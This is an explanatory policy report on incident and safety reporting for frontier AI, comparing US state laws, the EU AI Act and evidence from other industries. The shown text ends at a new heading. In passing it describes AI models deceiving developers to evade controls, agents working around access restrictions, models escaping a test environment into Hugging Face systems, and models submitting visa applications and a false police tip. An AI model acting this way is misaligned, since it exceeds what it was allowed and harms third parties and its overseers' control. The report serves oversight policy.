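# Reporting Safety Information About Frontier AI: How to Make It Work in Practice

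## What safety reporting is and which rules now apply

Safety reporting means that companies that build advanced AI models give people outside the company information about the dangers of those models. The recipient can be a government agency, a rival company, a group of independent experts or the public. The information covers a model's dangerous capabilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon), its test results, failures and safeguards, and how the company manages risk. Regular reports are due on a schedule or when a company releases a model, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An incident report is a formal notice to an authority that a particular kind of event has happened.

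The companies concerned are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models. For years most of this reporting was voluntary. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws that make much of it compulsory, though the New York and Illinois laws only take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The information gap

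A frontier developer chooses the training data, runs the safety tests and keeps the logs of what people do with its model. It often uses a model inside the company, which the laws call internal use, before anyone outside has seen it. Everyone else has to manage the risk with much less information. One result, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), is that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The paper contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and with finance, where regulators get privileged access to new products.

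Public records fill little of the gap. The AI Incident Database, which is crowdsourced, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covers tangible harms from AI systems already in use, not vulnerabilities, anticipated risks or events that nearly caused harm. A failure inside a company before a system's release would rarely appear in it, because nobody outside would know to submit it.

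Kolt and colleagues set three goals for reporting. The first is to raise awareness of risk among developers and governments, who need to know when and how models fail. Frontier models are hard to predict, so this knowledge quickly becomes outdated.

The second goal is better industry practice, which reporting could serve in two ways. A developer that learns of a new danger in a competitor's model can revise its own safety framework, the written account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Scrutiny could also change incentives, because a company that must hand over its test results is less able to speed up development at the expense of safety. This second effect is a prediction by analogy with older industries, and in 2024 no AI reporting regime had run long enough to test it.

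The third goal is to keep regulators informed. If a developer reports that a model has new cyber or biological capabilities, national security experts in government can propose further tests or restrictions. Without such reports, policymakers cannot tell which rules they need.

The goals of safety reporting do not all require the same audience. For example, a confidential report to one agency may give the government all the visibility it needs, while rival developers learn nothing from it.

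### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "reporting" for three different activities, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments. They share findings with one another before anything has gone wrong, so that all of them can prevent harm. This depends on trust, and participants stop sharing if they think that what they disclose will lead to a fine or a lawsuit.

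An event that meets a set definition triggers incident reporting, and the report is due within a set period. Reporting generally runs one way, from the company to an authority, and its purpose is oversight. A law or an agreement usually requires it.

Incident response means containing the damage, repairing it and recovering. It happens in real time, mostly inside the affected company, but outside lawyers, forensic specialists or government agencies join in serious cases.

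If a developer learns of a trick that gets a model to give instructions for a weapon, warning other developers about it is information sharing. If someone uses the trick and people die, the notice to the state agency is an incident report. Closing the attacker's account and repairing the safeguard are incident response.

The Forum warns that rule-makers cause problems when they treat these as the same thing. If taking part in a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will share less. If companies have to report a root cause before they know it, the agency will get an unreliable report. A law that requires companies to send reports also doesn't provide the staff to act on them.

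The Forum prefers narrow mandatory triggers, with lesser events left to voluntary channels, which suits its members because they are the companies that have to file. The concern about broad triggers is still fair. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to healthcare, and they too caution against thresholds so low that reports overwhelm the system. Leaving lesser events to voluntary channels is a more serious drawback if much of the useful information comes from them.

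### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim trace an incident through stages. A hazard is a condition of the system itself. A situation arises when the system meets an outside environment in which the hazard matters. An event may follow, which is a near miss if it could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event if it did. They call hazards and situations "issues" and use "incident" only for near misses and harm events.

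In an invented example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, tends to work around access restrictions when it gets stuck. This tendency is a hazard. The developer creates a situation by giving the agent a live internet connection. The agent then gets past the login page of a hospital's server but changes nothing, which is a near miss. It would have been a harm event if the agent had deleted the appointment records.

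Near misses matter because they far outnumber harm events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, and less than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harm event. Nobody knows whether the ratio in AI is similar. If it is, an authority that receives reports only of harm events misses most of the evidence and gets the rest only after people have been harmed.

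The three US state laws come close to that position. They require reports of "critical safety incidents", and three of the four kinds involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby materially raises catastrophic risk, and it is the only kind that can occur before anyone is hurt.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim identify seven choices in designing a reporting system, one of which is the stage at which a duty to report begins. The table lists their options. Its last column shows how California's law fits their scheme, based on an unofficial copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

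| Design choice | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability | Mainly accountability |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, their employees, governments | Developers and members of the public, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Safety and security |
| Stage of the risk | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | Mostly harm events |
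| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Mandatory for frontier developers |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open; confidential; anonymous | Confidential |
| Action after the report | Information sharing; disclosure; audit; regulatory action | Review, possible transfer to other authorities, yearly anonymized summary |

### Why learning and accountability pull apart

The policy goal determines most of the other design choices. Suppose an engineer discovers that someone left a safety monitor off for two days and no harm resulted. A reporting system built for learning needs the engineer or the company to report this voluntarily, in enough detail for other developers to check their own monitors. People volunteer such information when they have little to lose, so the designers of a learning system promise confidentiality, rule out punishment, and often send the reports to a body that cannot issue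 fines.

A reporting system built for accountability has to reach companies that would rather keep quiet, so it makes reporting compulsory, establishes who was responsible and backs the duty to report with penalties. If the same system also aims to encourage voluntary reports, those penalties deter them. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare in practice, and they suggest that a government that wants both may have to build separate systems.

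Each kind of reporting has had some success. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System takes voluntary reports, mainly from people who work in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but it gave the job of running the system to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. This total is better evidence that people will use such a system than of how much safer it made flying, because it counts reports, not accidents avoided. However, Wei and Heim also credit the system with revealing hazards that no other source had.

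Evidence on accountability comes from Kesari (2023), who studied US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Mandatory reporting reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practice.

The aviation model probably would not carry over to AI. A close copy for US railroads, also run by NASA, drew only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers compete hard and guard technical details. Their staff also have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programs.

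The state laws mostly favor accountability, but they differ in how much they separate the office that receives reports from the one that enforces the law. In California, developers report to an emergency agency, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. In New York, the office that receives reports must consider passing them to the attorney general. In Illinois, every incident report goes directly to the Attorney General. A company's lawyers will care about this difference because in all three states a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework, and an honest incident report may be the best evidence that it did.

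### What gets in the way

Kolt and colleagues list eight obstacles. Four of them face the developer that is deciding whether to report:

- Intellectual property: a report may reveal commercial secrets to competitors.
- Reputation: an admitted failure can hurt the business.
- Legal liability: disclosure may invite lawsuits, and a duty to disclose test results may discourage rigorous tests.
- Coordination: a company hesitates to expose itself unless its competitors do the same.

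The other four can keep the whole system from working even when developers take part:

- Resources: developers may lack the means to collect and document the information.
- Misreporting: reports may be wrong or incomplete, by accident or by design.
- Information hazards: criminals may intercept a report, or a recipient may misuse it.
- Institutional capacity: recipients may be unable to protect, analyze or act on what they receive.

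A legal duty to report largely solves the coordination problem, because every covered competitor must report too. It does not by itself build institutional capacity, and it can increase the fear of liability.

### The four laws

The three state laws follow the same model. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, recounts that the two states at first differed widely on definitions, duties and penalties, and that the amendment, signed in March 2026, brought New York into line with California. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), closely tracks the other two laws but also requires an independent audit.

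The EU wrote its rules separately. The AI Act sets the duties, and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that decline, as Meta did, must show that they comply with the Act by other adequate means. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

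The state entries below follow the text of SB 53, the amended RAISE Act as published by the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU entries follow METR for coverage, risks and recipient, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) for dates and fines.

| Law | Who is covered | Which risks | Who receives reports | Start dates | Maximum penalties |
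|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident involving weapons assistance, autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from control | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
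| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state; academic research exempt | Same as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Same as California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Same as New York, including the daily penalty |
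| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and placed on the EU market; the AI Office can add or exempt models | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; harmful manipulation | European AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

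The "operations" are the individual calculations a computer performs in training, and the state laws count those used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original run. Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations falls outside the state definitions however capable it is, and California only encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that figure, and the AI Office can also apply the EU's rules to a model below that threshold. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether the state should update its definitions.

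A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties in all three statutes apply only to large ones. A smaller company that doesn't report a critical safety incident therefore breaks the law but doesn't face a fine under it.

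A $1 million state fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover and would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. State penalties can add up over several violations, and a public lawsuit by an attorney general can hurt a company in other ways, but state fines alone are unlikely to make a large frontier developer candid.

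New York and Illinois also require registration, which California does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement that names its owners and contact persons, and it must pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The two states' provisions are nearly the same, although METR lists this among the distinctive features of the Illinois law. New York's office can also write rules and add reporting requirements without a new statute.

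### What has changed since July 2026

Illinois is the newest of the four. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July and told reporters that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. The enrolled text gives dates for particular duties but no effective date for the act as a whole. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and METR both give 1 January 2027.

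The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, came into force in late July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it delayed the obligations for one large group of "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act singles out because of what people use them for, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not delay the duties on frontier models, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, request that the developer withdraw the model from the market. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the amendments let the Office carry out on-site inspections and impose periodic penalty payments.

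It is unclear how strictly the Office will enforce the rules. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Office has said it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are in effect working conversations with the company. The firm also warns that an inaccurate answer to a formal request can itself lead to a fine.

A bill introduced in May 2026 would add third-party compliance checks to New York's law. Smith Moses (2026), a site that tracks legislation, listed it as in committee in July. Guides to New York's rules can be out of date. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), updated in August, still describes the RAISE amendment as moving through the legislature, although MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported Hochul's signature on 27 March.

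KPMG's account is more reliable on the larger uncertainty, which is federal policy. An executive order of December 2025 aims to limit state AI laws that the White House considers excessive, and KPMG could not yet tell whether it would lead to a challenge against these three. Under each of the three laws, a developer can comply by following a federal rule on incident reporting once the state designates that rule as equivalent or stricter. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

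## Voluntary reporting, legal duties, or both

Hardly anyone in this debate wants only voluntary or only mandatory reporting. Anthropic has argued for a legal duty and against detailed rules in the same document. In 2026, OpenAI published a series of reports on its own agents' failures and asked Congress to make incident reporting compulsory. The disagreement is over which information the law should require and which it should leave to a company's judgment. AI reporting laws are too new to settle this, so most of the evidence comes from aviation, rail, hospitals, cars and data breaches.

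### The case for voluntary reporting

Supporters of voluntary reporting think that companies reveal more when a report can't hurt them. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Laseter, quoted in Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), concluded from this that policymakers should be wary of rules that discourage disclosure. Laseter thinks the worst outcome is companies hiding weaknesses because they expect a report to bring automatic punishment or a needless shutdown.

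Voluntary reports can also come sooner, because a company doesn't first have to work out whether the event fits a legal definition. That can be hard. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the Hugging Face breach with the definition of a critical safety incident that the three US state laws share. Only one category could apply, and they found each part of it uncertain: whether the models had deceived OpenAI, whether OpenAI had designed the test to bring out this behavior, and whether the breach showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

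A statute must define what triggers a report in terms a court can apply, but a voluntary channel can accept reports of anything that worries an engineer, including near misses such as an agent that tried a forbidden action and failed.

The last argument for voluntary reporting is that a company can change what it reports from one model to the next, without waiting for a legislature to amend a law. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) warns that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods of evaluating models go out of date within months.

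### The case for legal duties

Anthropic makes the main argument for adding a legal duty to voluntary reporting. The largest developers already publish safety frameworks and test results, but they could stop, and a law would require them to continue as models become more powerful. Developers may also become more tempted to stop over time, since a more capable model can produce more embarrassing results.

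Supporters of a duty also point out that it applies to every competitor. Arnold and Llerena observe that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications on a live State Department website, and a White House task force responded with a stern warning to the whole industry. A competitor that had found something similar and kept quiet would have faced no questions. A duty to report corrects this only if companies are penalized for staying silent and somebody has a fair chance of discovering that they did.

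Others object to relying on companies' goodwill. After the Hugging Face breach, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, replied in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* that the breach should end the illusion that such initiatives are enough. In *The Courtesy Regime*, the newsletter writer harmoniousdiscourse grants that both OpenAI and Hugging Face behaved well, but objects that no law in California, Washington or Europe required either of them to say anything.

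That is slightly overstated for Europe, where duties on frontier models already applied, although the AI Office couldn't yet enforce them. For the US, it is close to what Arnold and Llerena concluded.

### What other industries found

People who prefer voluntary reporting most often cite aviation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works because pilots can report a mistake to NASA without asking their airline, and because they trust NASA's protection, which covers them personally. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) lists pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew and maintenance technicians among the system's users.

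But aviation also requires all significant accidents to be reported to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates their causes. NASA's voluntary system collects reports of mistakes and hazardous situations that the accident rules would miss. Aviation is therefore good evidence for combining voluntary reporting of near misses with a duty to report accidents, but not for relying on voluntary reporting alone.

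Fewer than 3% of railroads joined the railroad version. One likely reason is that a railroad has to sign up before its workers can use the system, so managers decide whether anyone can report. Voluntary AI reporting mostly works the same way, because the company decides what to disclose. To match aviation's results, an AI scheme would have to let individual engineers report without their employer's agreement.

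The starkest numbers come from hospitals. Dixon and Frase cite a 2005 analysis of two reporting systems that covered New York State. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, more than 60 times the 176 that The Joint Commission, an accreditation body, received from the state through its national voluntary system over a similar period.

The ratio exaggerates the effect of the legal duty. The voluntary system asked only for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, so some of the 11,028 events may not have met its criteria. But the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Another voluntary program, a federal one for patient safety, had 103 registered providers when the US had 6,129 hospitals. The agency that runs the program admits that the data are not representative and cannot show how common any safety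 problem is.

New York introduced new protocols in 2001 after an analysis of reports of operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but with numbers this small, chance could account for much of the drop.

Medical device reporting follows the same pattern as hospital reporting. US law requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Manufacturers submit the great majority of reports.

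In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration made crash reporting mandatory for manufacturers and operators of cars with automated driving features. Between 2016 and 2021 it had investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. Between July 2021 and May 2023 it recorded 522 crashes. Dixon and Frase think the requirement probably helped cause the increase. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because an agency investigates only some of the crashes it hears about, and more of these cars were on the road in the later period.

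None of these counts proves that anyone became safer. Kesari's study of data breaches comes closest, because it measured a fall in identity theft complaints. Exemptions in breach laws can also shape behavior. Many of these laws excuse a company from giving notice if the stolen data were encrypted, so a company can avoid the duty by encrypting its records. This mostly helps customers, but it also means the authorities never hear of some breaches.

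The state laws don't count deception by a model as a reportable incident if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. This exemption makes sense, because otherwise companies would have to report every successful test for deception. But it also gives them a reason to describe the purpose of their tests as broadly as possible, so that whatever the model does is exempt.

Cybersecurity reporting in the US has moved from voluntary toward mandatory. For years the government published guidance encouraging companies to share information about threats, but companies struggled to find reliable sources and weren't sure what they could legally share. In 2022 Congress passed a law directing the government's cybersecurity agency to require critical infrastructure providers to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

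These cases support a legal duty to report serious events that a law can define in advance. Voluntary systems worked well only where individuals could file reports themselves and trusted the recipient.

### Making a promise expensive to break

Kolt and colleagues suggest a way to strengthen voluntary reporting without a statute. Developers would commit jointly in advance, and each would pay a deposit before joining, which it would get back in installments as long as it took part in good faith. The proposal is a single sentence in their paper and includes no amounts, so the figures below are invented.

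Suppose a developer deposits $50 million with an independent trustee, who returns $5 million after each of ten quarters. If the trustee discovers that the developer has hidden an incident, the developer loses whatever the trustee still holds. The chance of discovery is one in four. Reporting an incident costs the developer $4 million in lost business.

| Quarter | Deposit still held | Expected loss from hiding the incident | Cost of reporting it | Cheaper choice |
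|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $12.5 million | $4 million | Report |
| 7 | $20 million | $5 million | $4 million | Report |
| 8 | $15 million | $3.75 million | $4 million | Hide |
| 10 | $5 million | $1.25 million | $4 million | Hide |

The scheme stops working after almost two years, because each repayment leaves the developer with less to lose. The trustee could keep the full deposit until the end, or require the developer to top it up, but either option would tie up more of the developer's money and make joining less attractive.

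A deposit also fails for the worst incidents. If an admission would cost the company $500 million, a deposit of $50 million makes no difference, even in the first quarter. With the same chance of discovery, the deposit would have to exceed $2 billion to matter. Somebody has to decide what counts as good faith. A developer that never joins also has nothing at stake. A deposit therefore works best for routine participation: filing on time, answering questions and passing on ordinary near misses.

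Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual insurer instead, which would also put the developers' own money at risk. The insurer would enforce standards, organize peer review of incidents and pool safety research. Members of a mutual insurer pay for one another's losses, so each would have a reason to ask questions when another stayed silent.

### From pledges to binding law

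AI reporting began with voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the White House announced in July 2023. The companies agreed to report their systems' capabilities and limitations and to let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. Dixon and Frase point out that the commitments did not specify that companies should report incidents to any outside body.

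President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued that October, made reporting compulsory. Developers had to tell the federal government about their training of powerful models, who possessed the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. It left the exact content and form of the reports to be decided later, a gap that Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

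The states then took over and kept the figure of 10²⁶ operations. Companies' attitudes also changed. OpenAI at first opposed California's SB 53 and later lobbied to toughen it, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

AI companies voluntarily disclosed more in 2026 than in any previous year. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. Anthropic also published a report on unintended actions that its models had taken on real websites. The state laws would probably have revealed few of these events, because they require reports only in narrow circumstances.

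The Hugging Face disclosures were useful partly because they were public. Arnold and Llerena describe how academics, policy specialists and even employees of OpenAI and its competitors analyzed the published facts within days. A confidential notice to a state agency would not have started that discussion, and it might not have contained much, since the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

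Voluntary disclosure also left important gaps. OpenAI's account did not explain how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received, or how their safeguards differed from those of public models. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the models did something remarkable or the test was badly secured.

The 19 cases have a similar weakness as evidence, since a company that reports voluntarily chooses which cases to publish. The total doesn't measure how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, and it can't be used to compare OpenAI with other developers, because a less candid company could have more failures and publish fewer of them.

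The biggest disappointment was how slow the reporting was. Most of OpenAI's cases dated from May or June. Anthropic's model submitted visa applications in May and August, and the company told the State Department in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and informed the police in early October.

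In the Philadelphia case, a legal deadline would have saved only days, because the company was unaware of the event for most of the delay. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an event doesn't help the company discover it sooner. To speed up discovery, a law would have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

### The unclear federal position

No federal statute requires frontier developers to report safety incidents, but the White House has asked for a good deal of information, in language that ranges from invitation to threat.

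An executive order of June 2026 set up what it calls a voluntary framework, under which the government can see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, an article from October 2026, gives reasons to doubt that companies are free to refuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request.

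On 29 September the White House announced a further executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them. The accord is nonbinding, though Trump calls it "morally binding". A task force called the Super Intelligence Force is responsible for carrying out the accord.

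The tone changed within two weeks, when the task force declared on 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications, that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the task force considers this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The task force's leaders added that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

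The legal force of this demand is doubtful. The statement included no penalties or means of enforcement. Under US law, a White House declaration cannot impose a duty on private companies without a statute behind it. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require information from industry. The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan.

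A company would still be unwise to ignore the demand, because the government showed in June that it can use export controls to take a model off the market without a reporting law. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI companies.

The practical arrangements came later and are still incomplete. Emil Michael, a senior defense official, is designing the system companies will use to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). On 16 October three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices include channels for reporting near misses. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the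 task force may also let the industry set up its own organization for safety and security standards.

By November, officials had reportedly moved from that threat to an offer of leniency. At a White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials reportedly advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for cybersecurity incidents for at least 12 months, so that companies would report serious ones. They argued that existing enforcement standards may be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, attributes this account to one anonymous official, so companies can't safely treat it as a promise of immunity.

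It is also hard to reconcile with what other officials have said. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told AI companies that the government would not shield them from liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The White House has said that it wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that current law covers agents that act on their own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The threat of lawsuits discourages candid reporting. Hoefer points out that a good incident report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff needs to prove.

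On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord remains nonbinding, so missing a deadline would not break the law.

Congress could settle the matter, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared three proposals in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They would change reporting in different ways:

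- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. A federal regulator would still have to gather information in order to evaluate models.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A company would have to satisfy the government before release, which gives it a strong reason to hand over test results.
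- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see some incidents for themselves. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could make companies more guarded in what they write down.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to file reports with the states.

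### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules, and the objections

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for binding national rules. Stanciuc's list of the requests includes clear rules on incident reporting, mandatory monitoring for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and prompt written notice when a model bypasses security controls. OpenAI also wants common testing protocols, independent assessment, and a mandatory evaluation before a model's release. It backed four California bills on the theory that states can build a national baseline for Congress to adopt later.

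The request for written notice is more demanding than the state laws. Notice would depend on what the model did, so a company wouldn't have to decide whether the model had been deceptive or whether catastrophic risk had increased. The request would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face breach.

Critics distrust the motives of companies that ask for regulation. Stanciuc remarks that such a company usually wants a particular kind. A large developer already has the lawyers and test teams that such rules require, while a smaller competitor would have to hire them. This objection is weaker for incident reporting than for testing, because a short notice costs little to prepare and a revenue threshold like the one in the state laws can exempt small companies from the expensive duties.

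Zephyr Teachout writes in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator for AI alone, and federal preemption, which would stop states from enforcing their own laws. If a federal reporting duty came with preemption, the public could end up with less information than it gets now. This is a good reason to read a bill's preemption clause before its reporting clause, but it isn't an argument against reporting duties themselves.

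A more practical objection is that a duty to report test results discourages testing. Arnold and Llerena think a law can prevent this by setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company gains nothing by skipping one. Their answer to Anthropic's objection to rigid standards is to let an agency update the reporting rules without waiting for a new statute.

### How a mixed system divides the work

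Dixon and Frase recommend three reporting channels: mandatory reports from organizations, voluntary reports from organizations and individuals, and reports from the public. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents. California's SB 53 already combines trust with compulsion. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), companies design their own risk management under the law and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain the power to check their claims.

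It is harder to decide whether each kind of information belongs under voluntary reporting, a legal duty, or both. Arnold and Llerena sensibly suggest that the less a report requires of a company, the wider the range of events that can trigger it. A law could require short notices for many events and detailed reports only for the few that warrant them. The table is based on this principle and on evidence from other industries.

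| Information | Duty or choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, serious injuries, major damage, stolen model weights | Duty: quick notice, full report later | The authority may have to act, and companies have the strongest motive to stay silent |
| A model escapes its controls but harms nobody | Duty: short notice | Companies can recognize the event without judging how dangerous it was |
| Safety frameworks, test results, internal use | Duty: regular reports | Companies could otherwise withdraw them |
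| Other near misses and weak safeguards | Choice: to a body that cannot punish | A law cannot list them all, and fear keeps them hidden |
| New attack methods and fixes | Choice: between developers | Speed matters more than completeness |
| What employees, users and researchers notice | Choice: direct to an outside body | The company may not know, or may not want to tell |

The second row is the most contested. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most events of this kind to voluntary channels, and the state laws cover few of them. The events of 2026 are a good argument for broader legal duties. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face did, so nobody knows whether or when OpenAI would have disclosed it if Hugging Face hadn't noticed it.

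A system with this many channels needs a way to combine their reports, because different people know different things about the same event. Aviation again shows that this can work. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that someone else had already filed.

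Product recalls are another model for combining legal duties with voluntary reporting. Parker, a professor at Darden, notes that companies sometimes find defects that neither customers nor regulators can observe. Only the company can then start a recall, and a good recall system makes it easy to come forward while allowing the regulator to step in.

The White House has so far applied both approaches to the same incidents, with a warning in October and an offer of leniency in November. A company that finds a near miss in December can't tell which to expect. Michael's reporting system could remove that doubt by stating, before the next incident, which events a company must report and which it can report without fear of punishment.

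## What to report regularly, and to whom

Regular reports are the easiest kind to require by law, because nobody has to judge whether an incident has happened. Deciding who should read them is difficult. A list of a model's weak points would help a government agency plan its tests, but could also help a criminal plan an attack. An account of how a company trained the model would be very useful to its competitors.

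### Three categories of information

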